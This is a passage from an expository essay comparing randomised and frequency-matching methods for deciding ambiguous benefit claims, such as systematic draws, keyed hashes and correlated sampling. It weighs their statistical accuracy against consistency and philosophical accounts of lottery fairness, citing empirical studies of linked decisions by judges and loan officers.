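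Efron's fixed bias gives each patient an even chance in a trial with equal groups, because the two groups are treated symmetrically, but it does not transfer directly to a 30/70 mix. Suppose the benefit system pays a claim with a 30% chance when it is exactly on target, 50% when it is behind and 10% when it is ahead. Claim 1 has a 30% chance of being paid. If the system pays it, the system is then ahead; if the system checks it instead, the system is behind. Claim 2 therefore has a 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38% chance of being paid.

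Kuznetsova and Tymofyeyev found a similar distortion in a published method for trials with unequal groups. The method lists every sequence of assignments that stays within a set distance of the target and picks one at random, with equal probability. In a trial that should give 40% of patients the first treatment, the third patient has a 50% chance of getting it, while the first, second, fourth and fifth have 37.5%. A patient's chance therefore depends on when she arrives, even though the totals come out right. Kuznetsova and Tymofyeyev consider this undesirable because it can bias a trial even when neither doctors nor patients know who is getting which treatment.

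Their solution, *brick tunnel randomization*, keeps the total within one of the target at every step and adjusts the odds so that each patient's chance before any draws are made stays the same. In the running example, the system pays claim 1 with a 30% chance. If it pays claim 1, it must check claim 2. Otherwise, it pays claim 2 with probability 3/7, which gives claim 2 a chance of 0.7 × 3/7 = 30% overall. The later odds follow in the same way. The total is as accurate as with a systematic draw, but the system uses fresh random numbers as it goes, so claims 1 and 11 no longer always get the same decision.

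A shuffled block is also a correcting coin, because its chance of "pay now" always equals 30% plus the shortfall divided by the number of cards left. The correction is weak at the start of a block, when many cards remain, and complete at the last card. So the practical differences between these methods are in how strongly they correct and when.

### When probabilities differ and claims arrive one at a time

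The agency may want to set a case probability for each claim and still control the total. Computer scientists call the general technique *dependent rounding* because it turns fractions such as 0.1 or 0.5 into yes-or-no decisions that depend on one another. One version takes two claims at a time and moves probability from one to the other until at least one has a probability of 0 or 1.

Suppose two claims have chances of 0.1 and 0.5. The system gives the combined 0.6 to the first claim with probability 1/6, or to the second with probability 5/6. The first claim's average chance is still 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1 and the second's is still 0.5, but one of them now has a chance of zero, so the system will check it. The system then pairs the other claim, which has a chance of 0.6, with a new one. If the new claim has a chance of 0.5, the two add up to 1.1, so one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0.1. The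 system continues until at most one claim has a fractional chance, and a final draw decides that one.

This leaves each case's probability unchanged and brings the total to within one of its expected value. Unlike the systematic draw, it never makes two claims more likely to get the same option than independent draws would. However, one claim is always waiting for the next comparison, so the method works if the office decides its claims in a batch each evening, but not if each claimant needs an answer at once.

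Online advertising platforms also have to choose an advertiser for each space as soon as someone opens a web page, and researchers developed *online correlated selection* for them. *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (Fahrbach, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which only an advertiser's most valuable space counts, so repeated wins are partly wasted. The algorithm often narrows the choice to two candidates. If it tossed a fresh coin each time, an advertiser that was a candidate *k* times would lose every time with probability 1/2^*k*. Online correlated selection is designed to make this less likely while still giving each candidate an even chance on each occasion.

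*Understanding Zadimoghaddam's Edge-weighted Online Matching Algorithm* (2019) describes an early version. In some rounds, the algorithm tosses a fresh coin and records whether one of the candidate advertisers won. In other rounds, it looks up such a record and gives that advertiser the opposite result. An advertiser whose result is recorded in one round and reversed in another therefore wins exactly one of the two.

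It would be better still if every advertiser were certain to win once in any two rounds, but Fahrbach and colleagues note that this is impossible in general. Suppose A competes with B, and then C competes with D. If the third round is A against C, they must not both have lost before, so C has to win whenever A loses. If the third round is A against D, then D has to win whenever A loses. But C and D cannot both win the second round, and the algorithm has to pick between them before the third pair is known.

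On a scale where 0 means independent draws and 1 means this perfect alternation, *Improved Online Correlated Selection* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2021) proves that the best achievable level is between 0.167 and 0.25. At 0.167, an advertiser's chance of losing two successive rounds falls from 25% to at most 21%, and its chance of losing five from 3.1% to at most 1.5%. *Multiway Online Correlated Selection* (Blanc and Charikar, 2021) proves that an algorithm that makes its decisions independently cannot guarantee more than half the value achievable with perfect foresight, while the paper's algorithm, which links its decisions, guarantees 53.7%.

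Blanc and Charikar also extend the method to more than two options with any probabilities. They show that it cannot link all decisions to each other by more than a negligible amount, because the variance of a total, which includes the pair terms, can't be negative. Among a million claims with a 30% chance each, the average pair term cannot be lower than −0.21/999,999. Within a shuffled block of ten it can be −0.21/9, because the chance that the system pays two particular claims is 3/10 × 2/9, or 6.7%, instead of the 9% it would be with independent draws. Since only a few claims can be noticeably linked to each other, they link decisions that are close in time and leave distant ones almost independent.

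Their algorithm also separates two tasks, which the benefit office could copy. One part sets the probabilities and has no access to which options have won, while the other makes the draws and gets no information about the case except the probabilities. If the part that assesses the evidence had access to past results, it might rate evidence more generously when the system was short of prompt payments, and a claimant's case probability would then depend on the results of other people's draws.

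The results on advertising otherwise apply only in part to the benefit office. The office has the same two options every time, so the conflict between A, C and D does not arise, and a systematic draw gives much tighter control over the frequencies. Online correlated selection would be relevant if each claim could go to only two of many specialist teams and the office wanted no team to go without work for long.

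Methods built for advertising can also leave a large error in the total. Chen, Huang and Sun (2024), in *Stochastic Online Correlated Selection*, reduce choices with arbitrary probabilities to 50/50 choices between two options. For a 30/70 mix of paying and checking, their reduction sends each claim to "check first" with probability 0.4 and otherwise makes a 50/50 choice between paying and checking. Even if the system alternated strictly on the 50/50 choices, the number of those choices would still vary at random. With a million claims, the total number paid would have a standard deviation of 245. This is lower than the 458 of independent draws, but it still grows with the square root of the number of claims.

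### What happens when many copies run at once

All these methods require the system to have a record of its earlier choices. But a large agency might run 1,000 copies of the system on separate servers, each handling about 1,000 of the agency's million ambiguous claims a year without access to the other copies' choices.

If each server runs its own systematic draw, its number of prompt payments is one of two neighbouring whole numbers. Such a number has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the variances of separate servers add up. The total therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16 claims. If the servers' workloads are equally likely to end in any digit, the figure is closer to 13. The other methods give larger errors on the same assumption:

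| Method on each server | Standard deviation of the total, in claims |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 458 |
| Correcting coin (*k* = 0.1) | 32 |
| Shuffled blocks of ten | 20 |
| Systematic draw | 13 |

Separate memories are therefore good enough for the yearly total, provided that the random numbers on different servers are independent. If every server began with the same starting number and handled 1,005 claims, the expected number of prompt payments on each would be 301.5. The servers would either all make 301 or all make 302, so the total would be off by 500, which is more than the typical error of independent draws. Running counters that all start from zero have the same problem.

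The agency could instead draw one starting number at random and add 1/1,000 for each further server, going back to 0 after 1, so that the starting numbers are evenly spaced. Each server's starting number is still equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the probabilities for each case do not change. If all the servers handle the same number of claims, their errors almost cancel, and the overall total is within one of the target. The servers have to coordinate only once, at the beginning.

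Linking choices helps less when each copy handles fewer claims. If the agency starts a new copy for every claim, a systematic draw is the same as an independent draw. A running counter is much worse, because every claim is then a copy's first, which the rule assigns to "check first", so nobody gets prompt payment. A shared counter would prevent this, but each copy would have to read and update it before deciding, and the system would have to stop two copies from using the same count at once. Independent draws don't need this coordination, and neither does a keyed hash, a secret fixed function that turns each claim's features into a random-looking number.

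The memory problem is most serious for small subgroups, where independent draws also miss the target by the most. Suppose the agency wants the right mix in each of its 10,000 combinations of district and month. If each of 1,000 servers kept its own counter for every combination, there would be ten million counters for a million claims. If the claims were spread at random, about nine in ten would be the only claim on their counter, and the choices would be almost independent again. The agency could avoid this by sending all claims from a district to the same server. Each combination would then have a single counter, and the servers would not need to share memory.

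## Do identical cases get the same answer?

Suppose two flatmates with the same employer claim on the same day, and their claims are identical in everything the system takes into account. With independent draws, or any of the linking methods above, the system may pay one now and make the other wait for a check. The *agreement rate* is the probability that two identical cases receive the same option. With independent draws, the system pays both flatmates now with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and checks both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the agreement rate is 58%.

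### How agreement affects the total

Linking two choices changes their covariance, which is the probability that the system pays both claims now minus *p*², the value under independent draws. Call it γ. The system then pays both with probability *p*² + γ. It pays only the first with probability *p*(1 − *p*) − γ, and only the second with the same probability. The two claims get the same answer in all other cases, so

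agreement rate = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2γ.

Each pair also adds 2γ to the variance of the total, and *n* identical claims form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If γ is the average over all pairs,

variance of the number paid now = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)γ.

No method can achieve both an exact total and an agreement rate above 58% for a set of identical claims. An exact total requires zero variance, and therefore a negative γ, but an agreement rate above 58% requires a positive γ. The table shows four ways of deciding ten such claims.

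| Method | Average covariance γ | Agreement rate | Standard deviation of the number paid now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled block of ten | −0.023 | 53.3% | 0 |
| Independent draws | 0 | 58% | 1.4 |
| One draw for each half of the claims | 0.093 | 76.7% | 3.2 |
| One draw for all ten | 0.21 | 100% | 4.6 |

Counting pairs confirms the first row. Ten claims form 45 pairs, and if the system pays exactly three of them now, 3 × 7 = 21 pairs get different answers. The other 24 pairs, or 53.3%, get the same answer. In the last row, every claimant gets the same answer, but the system pays either all ten or none.

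Small changes in the agreement rate go with large changes in how much the total varies. With 100 identical claims, fixing the total exactly lowers the agreement rate by only 0.42 percentage points. Raising the rate from 58% to 59% increases the standard deviation of the total from 4.6 claims to 8.4.

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the same measure, which they call self-consistency, to study disagreement between models trained on random resamples of the same data. They trained 101 such models and calculated how often two of them agreed about the same person. If three out of ten models predict one outcome and seven the other, their formula also gives 53.3%. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, about half of the people had an agreement rate below 70%, and for nearly a quarter it was effectively 50%. That disagreement was accidental,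 and anyone who trained only one model would not have noticed it, whereas the benefit agency would be deliberately choosing an agreement rate of about 58%.

### Why neighbouring claims lose most

Exact matching lowers agreement by 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1) compared with independent draws. The reduction is 4.7 percentage points for a window of ten claims and 0.00004 points for a window of a million, so matching over a long window barely lowers agreement on average.

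But pairs can differ widely from the average. Under a systematic draw, the system never pays two neighbouring claims immediately, so neighbours get the same answer only when it checks both, which happens 40% of the time. Claims three places apart agree 80% of the time, and claims ten places apart always agree. Over a million claims, these rates average 58%, but the flatmates probably sent in their claims within minutes of each other, and they are more likely than two strangers to compare letters.

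If the office can wait until the end of the day, it can put that day's claims in random order before making the systematic draw. With 100 claims, any two then get the same answer 57.6% of the time, and the total is still exactly 30. Without this reordering, shuffled blocks are less extreme than the systematic draw, since claims in the same block get the same answer 53.3% of the time and claims in different blocks 58%.

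### The keyed hash

A *keyed hash* gives identical cases the same answer every time. The system writes the relevant features of a claim in a standard form, adds a secret key, and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a large whole number. It divides the result by the largest possible value to get a number between 0 and 1, and pays now if that number is below 0.3. The number looks random, but the same features and key always produce it, so the flatmates get the same answer even if different servers handle their claims.

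Web companies use hashing to decide which version of a page each user sees, and they usually hash something that identifies the user. Spotify's *What is a Deterministic Assignment?* describes combining a user ID with a *salt*, an extra piece of text, so that the same user always sees the same version. If a benefit office hashes the claimant's ID, she gets the same answer however often she asks, but her flatmate has a different ID, so their answers still agree only 58% of the time. To make identical claims agree, the system has to hash the features of the claim and leave out the claimant's identity.

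The hash function also needs testing. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) reports two faults in the method that the shopping company Wish had been using. The first was that the method used one hash to decide whether a user took part in an experiment and another to decide which version they saw, and the two results were not independent. When 10% of users took part, a test statistic that should have been about 100 was over 62,000, which meant that some results of the second hash were far too common. The second fault was that users' assignments in one experiment predicted their assignments in another. A new method with a single hash per user fixed the first fault, but the second disappeared only when the company also replaced the hash function. Similar faults in a benefit system could move the mix away from 30%, or make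 a claimant who was unlucky with one benefit more likely to be unlucky with the next.

The agency may also want to change the mix later. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* warns that changing the percentages in a running experiment can move users to a different version. The agency can limit such switches by comparing each claim's number with a single threshold. If it raises the "pay now" target from 30% to 40%, only claims with numbers between 0.3 and 0.4 switch, all from "check first" to "pay now".

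### When a few kinds of case dominate

With a keyed hash, all claims with the same features share one draw, so the accuracy of the total depends on the number of different kinds of claim. If *w* is the share of claims of a given kind, the standard deviation of the overall share paid now is √(*p*(1 − *p*) × Σ*w*²). If all kinds are equally common, the total is only as accurate as it would be with one independent draw per kind. The standard deviation is then 0.46 percentage points with 10,000 kinds and 14.5 with ten.

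One common kind of claim is enough to shift the overall share paid. Suppose that a fifth of all ambiguous claims come from people whose employer pays a week late, and that these claims look identical to the system. If their shared number is below 0.3, the system will pay about 44% of all ambiguous claims now, and otherwise about 24%. The share would almost never be close to 30%, however many claims the system handled.

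Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, prove limits on how well any fixed rule can imitate a random one. For at least one measure of performance, the fixed rule's error is at least the share of the most common case multiplied by the probability of its less likely option, or 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percentage points in this example. They also prove that hashing becomes accurate as the cases become more numerous and more evenly spread. In their experiments, on the measure they were optimising, hashing stayed closer to the random classifier than the usual method did on the test data for five of six datasets. The usual method always takes the more probable option, so in the benefit office it would check every claim, giving perfect agreement but no prompt payments.

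If the agency knows in advance how common each kind of claim is, it can do better than hashing each kind separately. With ten equally common kinds, it can deal each kind one card from a shuffled block of ten. Every kind then has a 30% chance, identical claims always get the same answer, and the total is exactly right. The formulas above don't apply here because they assume that all the claims are identical. With these ten kinds, the covariance is positive within each kind and negative between kinds.

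The chances may change from month to month as the agency learns more about each kind. *Sharp Normalized Covariance Bounds and Constant-Stretch Correlated Sampling on the Hypersimplex* (2026) studies methods that select a fixed number of items, each with its own probability, and reuse the same random numbers when the probabilities change. The aim is for small changes in the probabilities to change few selections. An agency could use such a method to keep its total fixed without reversing many earlier answers.

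However, seven of the ten kinds would still have to wait for as long as the agency kept the same deal. With either dealing or hashing, the agency could make a new assignment every month. For the kind that makes up a fifth of the claims, twelve monthly draws would cut the standard deviation of its contribution to the yearly share from 9.2 points to 2.6. But a claim in January and an identical one in February would get the same answer only 58% of the time.

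### When a trivial difference changes the number

A good hash function gives unrelated numbers for any two different texts, however similar they are. If one flatmate writes her income as "£412" and the other writes "£412.00", their agreement rate drops back to 58%. Cotter and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that someone could defeat by sending many copies of a message with different spacing. A claimant could similarly submit many versions of her form, and even honest claimants would get different answers because of trivial differences in formatting.

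The system can remove many such differences before hashing by using only the fields that matter and writing numbers in a standard format. It can also group similar claims, such as by rounding income to the nearest £50. But rounding creates boundaries, so incomes of £424 and £426 fall into different groups and get unrelated numbers. Cotter and colleagues point out that the designer has to choose groups whose differences justify different treatment. Larger groups also make the total less accurate. If the agency sorted its million claims into 100 equal groups, the share paid now would have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points.

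### Nearly identical cases

Suppose one flatmate's payslips are slightly clearer, so the system gives her a 32% chance of prompt payment and the other 30%. If the system gets its random numbers by hashing each flatmate's features, the two numbers are unrelated, and the answers differ with probability 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.32 = 42.8%. If it compares both chances with the same random number, the answers differ only when that number is between 0.30 and 0.32, which happens 2% of the time. No method that keeps these chances can make the answers differ less often, because the chances differ by two points.

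This technique is called *correlated sampling*. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues describe the problem in *Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2020). Two people, Alice and Bob, each have their own probabilities for the same set of options. They cannot communicate, but they see the same random numbers. Each has to choose according to their own probabilities, and they want to disagree as rarely as possible. They must disagree with probability at least δ, the distance between their probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all the options.

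A single shared number achieves this minimum when there are two options, but it can fail badly when there are many. Suppose Alice gives each of 100 options a 1% chance, and Bob does the same except that he gives the first option 2% and the last one nothing. The distance between their distributions is only 1%. But if they each divide the range from 0 to 1 among the options in order, Bob's extra 1% shifts all his later options up by 0.01, and he and Alice disagree 99% of the time.

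A method from Kleinberg and Tardos and from Holenstein avoids this. The shared source produces a series of pairs, each with a random option and a random number between 0 and 1. Alice takes the first option whose number is below her own probability for it, and Bob does the same with his. They can disagree only if the first pair that either of them accepts is one the other rejects, which has probability 2δ/(1 + δ), or about 2% in the example with 100 options. Bavarian and colleagues prove that no method can do noticeably better in general when there are many options. According to the survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019), researchers first defined the problem formally to simplify a proof in complexity theory. The result is purely mathematical, so it applies equally to benefit claims, although an office with two options needs only the single shared number.

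Correlated sampling also helps when the system assesses the same claim more than once. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) uses it to make two runs of a learning algorithm produce identical outputs with high probability. Two copies of the benefit system might read the same claim and arrive at chances of 30% and 32%. If both take their random number from a keyed hash of the claim's reference number, they will still give the same answer 98% of the time.

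Reusing the claimant's original draw also helps if she later sends in better evidence. Raising her chance of prompt payment from 30% to 32% can then change "check first" to "pay now", but never the reverse. With a fresh draw, a claimant who had been promised prompt payment would have a 68% chance of losing it after improving her claim.

It is hard to decide which claims should share a number. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, prove that giving every claim the same number is the best way to keep the answers to similar claims similar. But if every claim has close to a 30% chance of being paid, the system will pay nearly everyone or nearly no one. As a compromise, they use *locality-sensitive hashing*, which sorts claims into groups at random. The probability that two claims land in different groups equals the distance between them. A second hash gives each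 group its own number.

If the flatmates' claims are 0.05 apart on the chosen scale, they share a group 95% of the time. Overall, the probability that they get different answers is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.428, or about 4%. This figure is accurate if there are many groups and none is too large. Wu and colleagues also give a guarantee for all similar pairs together. In their example, there is at least a 75% chance that at least 76% of the pairs within a distance of 0.05 get identical answers. The agency still has to define the distance, which means deciding what makes two claims similar.

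### Asking twice and asking for reasons

If the system makes a fresh draw each time, a claimant who asks twice gets different answers 42% of the time. She cannot tell her landlord when the rent will arrive, and she has reason to doubt both answers. She may also learn to keep asking until she gets the answer she wants. The agency can prevent this by recording the first answer under her claim number and repeating it. Recording the answer works with every method in this comparison, and it does not affect the totals because a repeated request is not a new claim. Different claimants with identical cases can still get different answers.

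That disagreement still matters because claimants can't take their claims elsewhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of arbitrariness in machine learning, contrasts job seekers, who can apply to many companies, with people who face a single important decision in law or medicine. Benefit claimants are like the second group. The survey also notes that when a system tells someone how to get a better outcome, an update can make that advice wrong. If the office told a claimant that a bank statement would get her paid at once, then changed its key before she sent it, the office might break its promise.

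A claimant may also ask why she has to wait when her flatmate doesn't, since no difference between their claims explains it. Cooper and colleagues interpret a very low agreement rate as a sign that the learning process is too uncertain to justify either outcome. This is a serious objection to a system meant to find the right answer, but it is weaker here because the agency already accepts that the evidence is ambiguous and that both options have merit.

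Giving identical cases the same answer doesn't provide a reason for that answer. With a keyed hash, both flatmates wait, but a third person with a slightly different claim may not have to, and the only explanation is a number unrelated to need or honesty. Cooper and colleagues note that a process can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong. Consistency also makes the arbitrariness harder to see, which may be worse for the claimant if it makes the decision harder to challenge.

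The best reply is probably that a published lottery can itself be the reason. The agency could tell her that the evidence did not settle her claim, that it pays 30% of such claims at once by lot, and that her number was 0.62. This would answer her question truthfully and completely, because it explains why the agency used a lottery and why she has to wait while her flatmate doesn't. Cotter and colleagues observe that people often consider a lottery fair if they think its mechanism is fair, whatever their own result. They cite other research for this and did not test it themselves. People who enter a lottery voluntarily may also be more tolerant of losing than people who need money for rent.

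The reply also depends on how the agency runs the lottery. It has to announce the rule beforehand, use it only for ambiguous claims, and keep to the first draw. It should also let someone check the draws. If the draws use a secret key, the agency could publish the key after replacing it, so that claimants could recalculate their own numbers.

Frequency matching makes the decision more awkward to explain, because the office has to mention other people's claims. With a shuffled block, it might have to tell a claimant that she must wait because three earlier applicants had already received the "pay now" cards. People accept this kind of reason for a waiting list or a fixed number of places. It is harder to accept if the office could have paid her and made her wait only to keep its percentages exact.

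## Are similar people treated fairly?

A claimant who has to wait because three earlier applicants got the "pay now" cards may feel cheated, even though she had the same 30% chance as they did before anyone drew a card. Whether the office has treated her unfairly depends on what it ought to make equal. It could give similar claims *equal prior chances*, meaning equal case probabilities. It could go further and give them *equal current chances*, which are equal even to someone who knows every choice the system has already made. Or it could aim for *proportionate group results*, so that, for example, close to 30% of the claimants in each district or age group are paid promptly.

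Independent draws give every claim the same chance, both before any draws are made and when its own turn comes, because earlier choices do not affect later ones. They don't guarantee proportionate results, and small groups often end up well away from 30%.

A systematic draw for each group gives every claim a 30% chance of prompt payment before the draw starts and keeps the group's total within one of its target. Once the draw is under way, however, a claimant's chance varies widely with the decisions that came before. Just after a payment, the running sum is less than 0.3 above a whole number. Each claim adds 0.3, so the next two claims can't raise the sum to the next whole number, and those two claimants have no chance of prompt payment. The third has a two in three chance, and if the system checks her claim first as well, it is certain to pay the fourth promptly. Overall, a claimant who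 comes just after a "check first" decision has a 3/7 (43%) chance.

| Method | Equal prior chances | Equal current chances | Proportionate group results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Yes | Yes | Only in large groups |
| Running counter for each group | Only if claims arrive in random order | No | Yes, within one claim |
| Shuffled blocks for each group | Yes | No | Yes, at the end of each block |
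| Systematic draw for each group | Yes | No | Yes, within one claim |
| Correcting coin for each group | Yes, almost exactly | No, but the differences are usually small | Usually within about two claims |
| One draw for a whole batch, group by group | Yes | Yes | Yes, within one claim |

In the last row, the office collects a batch of claims and then picks 30% of each group at random. It decides the whole batch together, so every claimant has the same chance when the office makes the draw. Unequal current chances therefore come from deciding claims one after another. If claimants can wait until the evening, an office can fix its totals and still give them equal chances.

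### Why should a chance count for anything?

A claimant who has to wait gains nothing tangible from having had a chance, so it isn't obvious why the office should care about chances. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, raised the issue as an objection to the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarianism. Segal, in *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, gives a numerical example. Two people want a good that can't be divided, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Giving it to either person produces a total utility of 1. Tossing a coin gives each person an expected utility of 1/2, which also adds up to 1. Someone who cares only about the total has no reason to toss the coin, and Diamond thought this was clearly wrong.

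A utilitarian can reply that the example describes the outcomes too crudely. Getting the good after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because an official likes you, and society may value the first more. *Fairness and risk attitudes* finds some truth in this reply, but notes that the reply doesn't settle exactly how to redescribe the outcomes.

Diamond's example is a good argument for equal prior chances. If an official secretly picked three favourites out of every ten claimants, the totals would be the same as with a shuffled pack, but the other seven would have had no chance. The example is less helpful about current chances. Once the coin has landed, the loser has no chance, and the reason for tossing it might seem to be a reason for tossing it again. Nobody would keep tossing forever, so anyone who agrees with Diamond has to accept that a past chance can still count. That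 supports the systematic draw, because the claimant right after a "pay now" did have a chance when the system picked its starting number.

The philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper "Fairness" gives a fuller account of why chances matter, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its case for lotteries on that account. Broome says that a person has a "claim" to a good if others owe it to her for reasons of fairness. We can call this a fairness claim to distinguish it from a claim for benefit. If two patients have equally strong fairness claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a lottery overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser the next best thing to the kidney, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". If one fairness claim is slightly stronger, he finds it implausible that the other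 patient should have no chance, so he recommends a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims.

Brad Hooker objects that this goes too far, because a patient who would die without a medicine should not have to compete in a lottery with someone who would only lose a finger. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, which gives some of the supply directly to the people with the strongest fairness claims and draws lots for the rest. The benefit office already does something similar, because only ambiguous claims enter its draw.

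According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome thinks that people with equal fairness claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. On this view, checking every ambiguous claim would be perfectly fair, and paying 30% of them promptly would be less fair, even if the agency chose them by lottery. So fairness alone can't justify the target mix. The agency needs some other reason for it, such as relieving urgent need, and can then use fairness to decide how to share out the prompt payments.

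It also matters whether claimants have a right to prompt payment. Broome distinguishes rights, which determine what others must do, from fairness claims, which depend on comparing people. Jain and colleagues oppose lotteries in criminal justice for a related reason. They argue that drawing lots between defendants would be unfair because a court has to judge each one separately. If the law entitles every eligible claimant to payment within a week, the office cannot use a lottery to justify a longer wait. It may draw lots only where the law lets it choose which claims to check before paying.

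### Is it unfair to lose because of a place in the queue?

Nobody chooses to apply just after a "pay now", so the claimant in that position seems unlucky in much the same way as someone who loses a coin toss. John and Millum (2020) offer good support for this view in *First Come, First Served?*, where they argue that having waited longer has no moral weight of its own. A shopper with a full trolley resents a later arrival with two items who pushes in front of her, but not one who uses the express checkout. If frightened people began queuing for a scarce flu drug before the government had decided how to distribute it, that would not oblige the government to serve them first. John and Millum conclude that pushing in is wrong because it breaks rules that other people are following in a reasonably just system.

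They also argue that a lottery is no fairer than a queue if every order of arrival is equally likely, either in fact or as far as anyone can tell. If that is right, a running counter can be as fair as independent draws, even though it always checks the first claim and pays the second. The case for the systematic draw is stronger, because its random starting number makes the prior chances equal whatever the order of arrival.

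In practice, some orders of arrival are more likely than others. If the counter restarts every morning, the system always checks the first claim of the day, so people who have to apply before an early shift will wait more often than everyone else. John and Millum discuss earlier writers who opposed using waiting time partly because it tends to favour the privileged. Haustein and Jox (2024), in *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care*, criticise first come, first served even for a psychiatric day hospital where all eligible patients have roughly equal claims.

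Philosophers also disagree about when a lottery has to be fair. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) discusses Gerard Vong's criticism of Broome, whose account is synchronic, meaning that it assesses a lottery at a single time. Vong thinks this gives unfair results when the distribution extends over a period, and that a fair lottery must then be diachronic, or spread over time. The benefit office makes its payments over a period, so it has to choose between these views.

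Suppose the office shuffles ten decisions each morning and seals the list in an envelope until night. The eighth claimant's result is fixed before she applies, but a scratch card's result is also fixed before anyone buys it, and few people think that makes scratch cards unfair. Now suppose a caseworker reads the list as the claims come in. By noon he may know that no "pay now" decisions are left, and he still takes the eighth claimant's form. Her prior chance was the same as with the sealed list, but now someone at the office knows that she has no chance and could still give her one by starting a new list. Her complaint is probably fair but small, and keeping the list sealed mostly answers it. It becomes much more serious if the caseworker can use what he knows, for instance by holding back a friend's form until a "pay now" is due.

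The lottery that Jain and colleagues propose avoids the problem by treating all applicants as one batch. It fills a fixed number of places by picking one person at a time, and each remaining person's chance is proportional to the strength of their fairness claim. The number of people selected is exact, so this is a form of frequency matching, but people with equally strong claims have equal chances in every round.

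### What happens when officials link their decisions by accident?

Some officials seem to link successive decisions without intending to. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were all less likely to make a favourable decision if they had just made one.

The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 US immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. On average, judges granted asylum in 29% of cases, close to the 30% in the running example. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival, so a strong case should not make the next one weaker. But in the full sample, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial.

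The difference was 3.3 percentage points in a narrower sample. This sample left out judges who nearly always granted or nearly always denied asylum to the kind of applicant in question. It included only cases that followed another on the same day, where both applicants had come forward themselves or the authorities had apprehended both. Without an effect of that size, 1.6% of decisions would have gone the other way, which Chen and colleagues round to 2% in their introduction. For those applicants, the difference could mean deportation. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two denials. The effect was larger when successive applicants had the same nationality, and smaller among experienced judges.

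The loan data come from an experiment in India by Cole, Kanz and Klapper. Professional loan officers reviewed six past applications per session, in random order, and knew that their decisions would not affect any real loan. Some received a flat 20 rupees for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad. These officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the previous one, and this effect changed 2.6% of their decisions. Among those with moderate approval rates, the effect was 23 points and changed 9% of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect for officers with moderate approval rates fell to 5 points.

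The experimenters used a kind of frequency matching themselves, since 85% of the sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. An officer who noticed this would have had a good reason to reject an application after approving one. But nobody told the officers, and the effect was weakest among those whose pay depended on accuracy, who had the most to gain from noticing.

When a batter does not swing, a baseball umpire decides whether the pitch was in the strike zone, and a tracking system records where the ball went. Chen and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million such calls from 2008 to 2012. Comparing pitches in the same place, they found that umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call had been a strike, though their introduction gives 1.5 points as the main result. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for ambiguous pitches near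 the edge of the zone than for obvious ones.

None of these people had to meet a quota. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one result makes the other result more likely. A judge who has just granted asylum may expect the next case to be weak and read it that way. Chen and colleagues also checked whether people might be setting quotas for themselves. A judge with a quota should care how many grants she has made recently, not their order, but judges and umpires reacted most strongly to their latest decision. The smaller set of loan data did not show this. Chen and colleagues can't rule out a contrast effect, in which an average case looks worse after a strong one.

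They estimate the share of decisions that the effect changes as 2 × *d* × *a* × (1 − *a*). Here *d* is how much less likely a favourable decision is after a favourable one than after an unfavourable one, and *a* is the overall share of favourable decisions. The same formula works for frequency matching with a 30/70 mix:

| Who or what decides | Drop in the next person's chance, in percentage points | Share of decisions changed |
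|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges, narrower sample | 3.3 | 1.6% |
| Loan officers, flat pay | 8 | 2.6% |
| Moderate loan officers, flat pay | 23 | 9% |
| Correcting coin (*k* = 0.1) | 5 | 2.1% |
| Shuffled block of ten | 11 | 4.7% |
| Systematic draw | 43 | 18% |

All three forms of deliberate matching make a claimant's result depend more on the previous claimant's result than it did in the asylum courts. The comparison is rough, because the figures for people adjust for differences between decision-makers, and the figure for the shuffled block applies only to neighbouring claimants in the same block.

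The study shows that linked decisions can do harm when the merits ought to decide, but it doesn't test deliberate matching, so it doesn't show that matching is less fair than independent draws. A judge owes each applicant a decision on the merits, and tossing a coin would violate that duty as surely as reacting to the previous case does. At the benefit office, the ambiguous claims are assumed to be equally good, so linking them moves a prompt payment from one claimant to another with an equally good case. If some of the claims are in fact stronger than others, the office has a much bigger problem than the order of its decisions, and independent draws would not solve it either.

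### Do groups and repeat claimants get their share?

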